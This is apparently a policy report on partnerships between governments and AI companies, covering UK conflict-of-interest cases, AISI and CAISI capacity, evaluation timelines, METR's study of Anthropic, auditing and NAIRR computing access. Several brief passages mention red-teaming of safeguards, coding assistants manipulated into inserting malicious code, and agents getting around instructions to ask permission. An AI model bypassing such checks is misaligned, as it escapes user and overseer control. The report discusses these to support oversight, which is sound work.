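British departments rely more on their own judgment than on criminal law. They ask people to declare their interests and then decide what restrictions to impose, often without publishing the details. In September 2024 someone requested the declarations of Matt Clifford and Saul Klein under freedom-of-information law. Both owned shares in the AI company Faculty and held positions in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) or its agencies. The department had said that both had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior official. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the department released only part of the information.

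Faculty also lent an employee to Peter Kyle before he became technology secretary. openDemocracy (2026), a British news site, reports that the employee worked for Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, one day a week for two months during the 2024 election campaign. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000. In October, after Kyle had taken office, Faculty sent a mid-level employee to his department, DSIT, for four months. The government declined to tell openDemocracy what that person did, so the public could learn less about this secondment than about the help Kyle received in opposition.

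In Britain too, an adviser who sells shares can still have indirect interests. The consulting firm Hakluyt agreed to buy back a Downing Street adviser's shares at a fixed rate over time, but he kept a stake in an investment fund that partly owned several AI companies, according to openDemocracy. A rule that covers only direct shareholdings would not cover such a stake.

### British rules on jobs after office

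Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former officials to seek approval for many outside jobs in the two years after they leave government. Departments handle most cases, and the Civil Service Commission advises on the most senior civil servants. For instance, the Commission considered whether a former government chief digital officer could take a paid advisory post at UKAI, an AI trade body.

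In practice, the rules delay few people. DSIT published seven decisions covering 2023, 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, and none imposed a waiting period. Six of the seven people started their new jobs within three weeks of leaving. According to DSIT, one official became IBM's director of government and regulatory affairs the day after leaving. In 2026 the head of AI incubation joined the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, after 13 days.

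The department instead banned all seven from lobbying the government for one or two years and told them not to use privileged information. DSIT (2026) defines lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision or policy in one's own or one's employer's interest. But the conditions usually allow contact about work "on matters aligned with government policy", as well as ordinary day-to-day relationships with the department. A company that wanted to help carry out the government's AI plan could do a good deal of persuading under that exception.

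These rules are unlikely to deter many engineers, because engineers seldom want to lobby. They also fit secondees poorly, because they mainly cover new jobs and secondees usually return to their old ones. DSIT publishes decisions only for senior civil servants and special advisers of equivalent rank, so it wouldn't publish one about an ordinary engineer on loan from a developer.

Former ministers must also seek advice on new jobs. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, had been without access to government information for 14 months when he sought to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says this gap made his information less current, but that it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete. It also gives weight to his assurance that he wouldn't advise on specific British policies.

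### The official who came back

Laura Gilbert founded the government's Incubator for AI and led it until the end of 2024. In March 2026, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and lent her straight back to her old job. It called this a potential loophole in the rules against lobbying former colleagues.

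DSIT recorded a different employer for Gilbert. According to its record, she joined the Ellison Institute, a research organisation in Oxford, on 1 January 2025. She told openDemocracy that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute and that she had returned briefly to hand over to her interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. The Tony Blair Institute said she had agreed to help oversee that move. The Ellison Institute didn't respond.

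The Ellison Institute of Technology employed Dr Laura Gilbert and lent her to the Tony Blair Institute and to DSIT for one day a week each, according to her OpenUK speaker profile. The Ellison Institute's page about her says the two institutes were also working together on AI for governments. openDemocracy reports that she left DSIT after four months and became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute.

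These accounts make the case look less dramatic than the headline. A handover is an ordinary reason to bring someone back, and nobody has produced evidence that Gilbert lobbied for either institute. But openDemocracy was right about the weakness in the rules. For two years, DSIT's conditions allowed her to contact the government only through official channels and barred her from lobbying it for her new employer or that employer's partners. Such conditions are designed for former officials who seek access from outside government, and they do little when the department invites one back as an adviser.

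The Tony Blair Institute paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months at DSIT, where he advised on delivering the government's AI plan, according to his LinkedIn page. The institute said he had announced the secondment at the time. The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules applied to all secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, objected to asking staff from such institutes to help write technology policy at all.

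Westgarth's announcement was better than secrecy, but the public shouldn't have to search LinkedIn to find out who works in a ministry. A register could list each secondee's lending organisation, dates, duties, recusals and source of salary. It would have made clear which institute employed Gilbert. Testers who work on biological weapons or hacking might reasonably not want their names published, so the register could list only their employer and type of work. It would show journalists where to look for influence, but not what a secondee had advised.

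### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to stay at ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers.

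Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" two days later. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he didn't want his new role to become a distraction from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. ARIA said that the department responsible for it had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust safeguards. Anthropic said Clifford had not taken part in or seen ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

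On 7 September Liam Byrne, a second committee chair, asked ministers to publish the assessment and say whether they would review the rules on moves to technology companies. In his letter, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked how much the department had considered appearances.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, McDonald (2026) wrote, and in August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and wouldn't use ARIA's information to help the company. After the resignation, the department asked him to remain until 6 November under further restrictions:

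- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during that time.
- Clifford would stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
- He wouldn't use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA would report to the department every fortnight on how it had used the restrictions.

McDonald was confident in these measures but had asked officials to look at how the department could handle conflicts better. In his letter, he described the August assessment without publishing it, and he didn't say what sort of conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal.

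Recusal suits a board member whose outside interest comes up once or twice a year. But much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who kept away from everything that might favour Anthropic could miss many of the agency's important decisions. For two months, the later restrictions also prevented ARIA from forming a partnership with a leading developer because of its chair's other job.

### Would a two-year cooling-off period help?

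Von Knebel suggests that governments consider barring regulators for at least two years from working for companies they used to oversee. He acknowledges that cooling-off periods can make it harder to attract talented staff.

The proposal would be unworkable for company secondees without an exemption. Engineers accept secondments because their jobs are waiting for them, and few would come if they had to spend two years elsewhere before returning. A government that applied the ban to them would in effect end secondments from the companies it regulates. If it wanted that result, it could more simply refuse such secondees.

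If Britain extended the ban to AISI, its permanent testers could be barred from working for most of the leading developers at once. Someone at the top of AISI's pay range who stayed two extra years instead of taking Anthropic's lowest advertised London salary would give up £230,000 before tax, not counting equity. Many testers wouldn't get such an offer, but the ones AISI would most like to recruit probably would. Engineers who left for unrelated work would also lose touch with current methods.

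Making regulators wait two years before taking industry jobs should weaken the motive that led patent examiners to favour future employers. But SEC lawyers showed no such favouritism on average, and the payroll study of American regulators estimated that removing every existing limit on their later jobs would have only a slight effect. If AI regulators behave similarly, a two-year ban would probably make them modestly stricter but seriously reduce recruitment.

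A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. A former tester could join a developer immediately, but for a year she could not deal with her old institute on the developer's behalf or help the developer prepare for tests she had designed. After a year, much of what she knew about particular unreleased models would be public or out of date. A full two-year ban is easier to justify for the few officials who decide on fines at a body such as the EU AI Office, because they have the most to offer a future employer. Governments could pay them for part of that time.

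Von Knebel also wants regulators to offer competitive salaries. A ban would be easier to accept after salaries rise, but imposing it before then would worsen the shortage of testers.

His other safeguards should deter fewer people. He would publish a list of all substantive meetings between regulators and companies, with the topics discussed. This would work well for ministers and senior officials. Testers may speak to a developer every day during an evaluation, so a monthly summary of their contacts would be more readable and less likely to reveal an unfixed flaw. Companies might move sensitive conversations to informal calls, which the list would miss.

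He also proposes an independent body to monitor industry influence. In Clifford's case, the department that sponsored ARIA decided for itself whether ARIA's chair could keep both jobs, and it didn't publish its reasoning. An outside reviewer might have asked earlier how often Clifford would have to recuse himself. For an engineer on a one-year secondment, though, the review would have to be finished within days, because a secondment can already take months to arrange.

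## Whether partnerships help governments keep pace with new models

A staff loan can take months to arrange, and developers now release new frontier models every few months. How well partnerships help governments keep pace depends on four things:

- the time between a developer finishing a model and government testers examining it
- the depth of the test
- the effect of the result on a decision, by the company or the government
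- how much the government still knows after the testers leave

Testing agreements have most improved how early and how deeply governments can test models. In 2025 AISI began attacking prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, and continued for three months. The agreements have had much less effect on whether a model is released, particularly in the United States.

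How quickly governments respond to new models is hard to measure because developers seldom say when they finished a model. Counting from the release date makes governments look faster than they are, since a company's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then.

Access also varies within a single government. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by late April 2026. But the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access weeks after the model's release, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

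### Hiring speed and model speed

An assignment under the IPA usually takes three to six months to arrange. If CAISI had asked to borrow a METR researcher in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researcher would have started between May and August.

| 2026 | Anthropic's models | The borrowed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 comes out | CAISSI starts the paperwork |
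| April | Selected organisations are using Mythos Preview | Waiting |
| May | – | Earliest likely start |
| June | The US government restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | At work, or still waiting |
| August | – | Latest likely start |
| November | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 come out | Three to six months into the job |

She would have missed the launch of Mythos Preview and perhaps the dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but she would have been in place for the November release, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

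The models also improve a great deal during the wait. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. According to Understanding AI, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but AISI's tests also show rapid improvement. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. If the length doubles every five months, the tasks become 1.5 to 2.3 times as long while an agency waits three to six months for a researcher, and about 28 times as long over a two-year loan.

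#### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, Anthropic's models now improve as much on these tasks while an agency waits six months for a researcher as they previously did in a year.

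Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR also guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

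The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR says one possible reason for the lower figure is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

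METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves less than a year away. One company's test scores are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. But even the lower estimate of 1.4 is a problem for an agency that hires as slowly as it did in 2024. Government testers can use AI to write tests and read logs faster, but it won't speed up background checks for new staff.

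The study was itself a partnership between Anthropic and the nonprofit METR. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR published the results on 5 November, a week after finishing. No government body has published anything comparable about a developer's internal research.

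However, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say how far they depended on removed material, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

The access did allow METR to challenge the company. Anthropic's August risk report covered the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this disagreement almost four months after the date of the models.

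### AISI and CAISSI compared

A permanent team doesn't have to wait for seconded experts when a new model arrives, because its members are already at work. AISI has been able to build a much larger permanent team than CAISSI.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan in 2025 and 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
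| Senior recruits from AI companies | From OpenAI and Google DeepMind | From OpenAI |
| Published findings | Include tests of leading American models | Since June 2026, tests of Chinese models only |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 | Voluntary |
| Influence | Ministers cite its tests; works with the NCSC | Little apparent effect on the decisions of June 2026 |

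News reports differ on how the budgets of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, compare. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. It counts $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. At $1.33 to the pound, the £66 million a year that AISI reports is 5.9 times the larger American figure and 8.8 times the smaller one. The loan covered financial years 2025 and 2026, and the latter ended on 30 September, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to CAISI's current budget.

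IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISSI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A $15 million budget would pay for about 43 such employees if the institute spent nothing on extra computing power or outside contracts. IFP thinks CAISSI needs $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Mythos Preview came out.

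More money would help only if CAISSI could spend it on staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of them hiring. Applicants must also be American citizens.

The difference in size doesn't mean American testers are less able. Transformer describes CAISSI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, and the institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In 2025 CAISSI found the flaws that could have let an intruder take over ChatGPT Agent. But OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. Some of CAISSI's results may be classified, and companies choose what to put in these reports, so the count is only a rough guide to who found more.

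AISI's weakness is that it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies, and now also on that of a foreign government. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that companies restored access after 17 days. A larger budget wouldn't have prevented the delay, which would use up more than half of a 30-day testing period.

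#### What remains when people leave

Both institutes have lost senior people. Jade Leung, who once led a governance team at OpenAI, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would become the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's AI taskforce on security. AISI therefore kept some access to her knowledge, but a part-time adviser can't replace someone who ran its technical work every day.

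AISI has also put some of its knowledge into Inspect, a set of software tools it publishes for building and running evaluations. Other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one. When the person who wrote a test leaves, colleagues can still run it, check its settings and adapt it to a new model. The software preserves less of the judgment behind a test, such as why its author distrusted a surprisingly good score, unless somebody also writes that down.

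Nobody has published figures on how long testers stay at either institute or how well their successors cope. Outsiders can learn how AISI did its work from its reports. CAISSI's staff can consult its unpublished evaluations, but a university researcher joining on loan would have to learn much about how it did its work after arriving.

### CAISSI's leadership and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director. According to Transformer, the White House had him removed after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared it a risk to national security.

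The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when officials chose Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office during Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. In both accounts, CAISI picked someone with recent experience at two leading developers and lost him almost at once.

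Conflict-of-interest rules could have dealt with any Anthropic shares Burns owned, but not with a quarrel between his former employer and the president. Another engineer thinking of leaving a developer for CAISI might now worry about politics as well as pay.

Fall resigned after a few months. In early November CAISSI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. By then its staff had also begun answering to more than one part of the government. Reuters, citing The Information, says that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CAISSI still formally reports to the director of NIST, but two former officials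 later told the Associated Press that it had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could change or play down CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move, which would bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

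The supporters are right that a technically excellent institute achieves little if nobody powerful listens to it. But in November CAISSI still had no permanent leader, and its budget had not grown. Cairncross and other officials had also told it to stop publishing its reviews, so testers who disagree with the White House would struggle to make their findings known. Sending the original findings to the relevant congressional committees, in secret where necessary, would let CAISSI keep its new influence and make it harder for anyone to alter the results unnoticed.

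### Did the tests affect decisions?

The June 2026 decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the clearest test of CAISSI's influence. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's export order took the model offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. The government therefore did fairly well on timing.

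Transformer nevertheless concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

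This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on AI risk. CAISI's tests may have mattered more than outsiders can tell. Officials also had to consider trade and foreign policy, which model tests don't measure. But according to the Brennan Center, the export order seems to have followed another company's warning about a way to bypass the models' restrictions. If a government can't show how it checked such a warning, people may suspect that one developer can use the government against another.

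AISI has more visible influence. Narayan, the minister for AI, used its results to explain to Parliament how quickly models were improving. Transformer also credits the institute with contributing to regulation and working with the NCSC. On 30 November AISI's directors published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Companies have changed their safeguards after AISI's tests.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their use. It notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when a company and the government's testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

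### Does the expertise reach regulators?

In October 2025, British ministers responded to a question about giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) binding powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). AISI's findings about models can therefore affect most of the rules only if they reach bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

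Personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, show how quickly those bodies can act. The four members of the DRCF asked the public for views on AI agents in autumn 2025 and held workshops together. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes the paper they published the following March, which examined how a single agent can come under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law all at once. Three more steps followed within a month in autumn 2026:

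1. On 30 October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explained how existing law applies to personal agents.
2. On 16 November, the four regulators sent a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, setting out what they expect of companies that offer agents, according to DRCF (2026).
3. On 23 November, FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

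This is fast for four separate regulators, and they had started a year earlier. The published descriptions of this work credit the regulators' own cooperation and the public's responses, and mention neither AISI nor borrowed experts. AISI staff may have advised in private, but there is no public evidence that AISI's tests shaped what the regulators now ask of companies.

Loosemore quotes the letter's complaint about late and uneven contact from companies, which also shows that legal powers don't guarantee early information. A company might, for instance, have briefed the FCA about payments but told the data protection authority nothing about the personal information its agent collects. Regulators can demand answers about a product on sale, but they need to know about it before launch to prevent harm.

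AISI could lend a tester to the DRCF for a few weeks at a time. The tester could show the four regulators how an agent gets around an instruction to ask permission, and which records a company should keep so that an investigator can see what happened. A loan between two public bodies would avoid most of the conflicts of interest that come with borrowing an engineer from a company. But it would take a scarce specialist away from testing, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff.

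### Outside auditors

Governments could instead have private auditors examine developers. In September 2026 the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

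The companies therefore must choose their auditors a month before they have to know what standards the auditors should apply. They can update the contracts later, but an auditor who has agreed to a narrow job may be slow to widen it. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. CAISSI would license independent verification organisations, and frontier developers would have to use one, though they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The bill would also move CAISSI out of NIST and authorise $100 million for it. Most Democrats thought the bill would override too many state AI laws, which left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts separately.

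#### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious partnership. Governments would decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. For example, a government might limit how much a model may help a novice make a biological weapon. The private regulators would compete to find the best way to test models and keep them within the limit, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

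The proposal addresses the shortage of public expertise. A private regulator could pay what a developer pays and hire without going through federal recruitment. Competition might also produce better tests than a single institute would. The government would need fewer specialists, since it would supervise a handful of regulators instead of examining every model.

If developers could choose their own private regulator, they might pick the least demanding one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and many top-rated ones later collapsed. Private regulators would also recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI and CAISI, and could easily outbid them.

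AI regulators are also hard to judge because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. A government can judge a food inspector partly by how many people fall ill, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which AI regulators are effective. It has to judge their methods instead, which requires people who understand evaluations.

#### Checking the auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such checks can work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as AI companies will under the Accord. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories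 polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the repeated measurements achieved on their own.

A government could copy all three changes for AI, but repeating a test on a frontier model takes far more skill than measuring smoke from a chimney. The government would also have to repeat enough tests. Suppose an auditor wrongly approves 5 of the 20 models it examines in a year. If government testers recheck two of the 20 at random and never miss a mistake, they have a 45 percent chance of catching at least one wrong approval. Rechecking five raises the chance to 81 percent.

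AISI might manage five extra evaluations a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for auditors in sensitive fields, while Britain's national accreditation service certifies the firms that meet them. CAISI, which has $10 million a year and no plans to hire, would find this harder. Both would also need a legal right to see everything the auditor saw, because a company can withhold the most informative evidence under a voluntary arrangement, as Anthropic did from METR's readers.

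## Whether partnerships widen access to AI development

Checking an auditor's work on an AI model takes skill, computing power and access to the model, and few people outside the large developers have enough computing power or model access. Partnerships could widen access to AI development by giving outside researchers computing power and models, helping small developers meet the rules, or giving the public a say in how companies build AI. So far they have helped researchers most and the public least.

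### Computing power for researchers

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting more online. A Stanford policy brief quoted by Tech Brew (2025) warned that research questions with no commercial use might go unstudied. The shortage of computing power also affects regulation, because universities are among the few places where a government can find experts who don't work for a developer.

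The American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched as a pilot in January 2024. NSF runs it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. The agencies mostly contribute data, expertise and time on supercomputers that already exist. The outside partners give computing time, models, software and training. These are some of their pledges:

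| Donor | Pledge | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing | – |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | – |
| Voltage Park | 1 million hours on H100 chips | – |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access | $1 million for work on safety, evaluation and social impact; the rest for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
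| Amazon | Cloud credits | At least 20 projects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude | 10 researchers working on climate change |

Maytal Dahan, who helps coordinate the pilot, explains the application process in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026). A researcher based in the United States sends a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines or models. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the committee, but applicants who want only government resources can ask to stay hidden from the other partners. The decision takes up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The researcher then has a year to use the resources and must publish the results openly.

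The NAIRR Pilot does not fund salaries. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its 2024 rules admitted start-ups and small businesses only if they had a federal grant. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists start-ups among the groups the programme should serve, but all five projects it features are academic.

#### One allocation and one frontier model

The NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Through the pilot, David Baker, a biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Texas supercomputer Lonestar, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

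CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that training OpenAI's GPT-4 would take 64 days on the equivalent of 5,000 H100 chips, or about 7.7 million chip-hours. Lonestar's A100 chips are about 40 percent as fast. If each of Baker's hours was an hour on one chip, training GPT-4 took nearly 4,000 times as much computing as he received.

The computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a frontier model in late 2026 would need a few hundred times as much computing as GPT-4, or about a million times Baker's allocation. Developers seldom publish the figures, and the largest training runs may have grown more slowly.

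The whole programme is also small by industry standards. CSET estimated in 2024 that Summit, an old supercomputer due to close that October, supplied 87.5 percent of the pilot's capacity. The federally supported machines on Dahan's January 2026 list contain 1,360 chips of the H100 generation. Training GPT-4 would occupy all of them for about eight months.

NAIRR therefore can't help anyone build a competitor to the latest models, but it can help people study AI. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used it to show that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into programs that seemed to work normally. A team at Northeastern University is building a service that lets other researchers examine what happens inside large language models. Both projects train people in skills that a testing institute needs.

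#### Awards and actual use

Researchers who are awarded access to AI models or computing may never use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics such access, including NAIRR and schemes run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven reported neither usage nor outcomes. Lavinda had herself won a free 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her university required a review even for free tools, and 18 days after her request she had received only an automated ticket. One delay at one university is little evidence of how common the problem is, but the programmes could measure it with little effort by recording when each recipient first logs in.

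NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 financial year through interviews and a document review, according to its evaluation plan. This could provide useful lessons for the permanent programme, but it can't show what the researchers would have achieved without the award. Comparing award recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out would be more informative.

#### Other public computing programmes

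| Programme | Where the computing comes from | Main users | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, US | Existing federal machines and donations | Academic researchers and teachers | About 900 teams and educators by September 2026 |
| AI Research Resource, UK | Publicly funded machines | Researchers and some companies | 5,448 AI chips in the largest machine, Isambard-AI |
| AI factories, EU | EU and national funds | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |
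| CalCompute, California | A planned public cloud | Researchers working in the public interest | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

Britain paid for new machines instead of relying on donations. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about four times as many H100-generation chips as NAIRR's federal machines had in January 2026. The British government intends to make the national computing resource that includes Isambard-AI 20 times larger by 2030.

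The EU's scheme does the most for small companies. An AI factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help businesses use it, and start-ups and small firms can use the machines for research free of charge. A company with a large project can apply for more than 50,000 GPU-hours, at least ten times Baker's allocation.

CalCompute is at the earliest stage. A 2025 California law directed a group of experts to design it, preferably for the University of California to run, but only if the legislature funded the work.

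NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years for a coordination and support centre to run the programme. A separate $100 million programme will pay for regional hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

### Whether donations make researchers dependent

Donors can stop providing services, and in January 2026 Dahan's list for applicants showed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". NSF had planned to complete the pilot that month, so the pledges may have run out. Even so, a researcher who had built a project around one of those services would have had to move it or wait.

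Pressure on public budgets makes donations harder to refuse. President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion in 2027. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The CREATE AI Act, a bill to write NAIRR into law, would let the programme accept private donations. Its sponsors say this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure", as CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) reports, but using donations to save public money would make it harder for the programme to do without them later.

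Donors can also influence what researchers study. Anthropic's pledge was for work on climate change, so a researcher testing whether Claude would help someone make a biological weapon couldn't have used it. OpenAI's pledge was more useful for oversight because it covered safety and evaluation. Outside reviewers judge every proposal before the companies help to match it, which limits favouritism, but donors can still attach conditions to their pledges.

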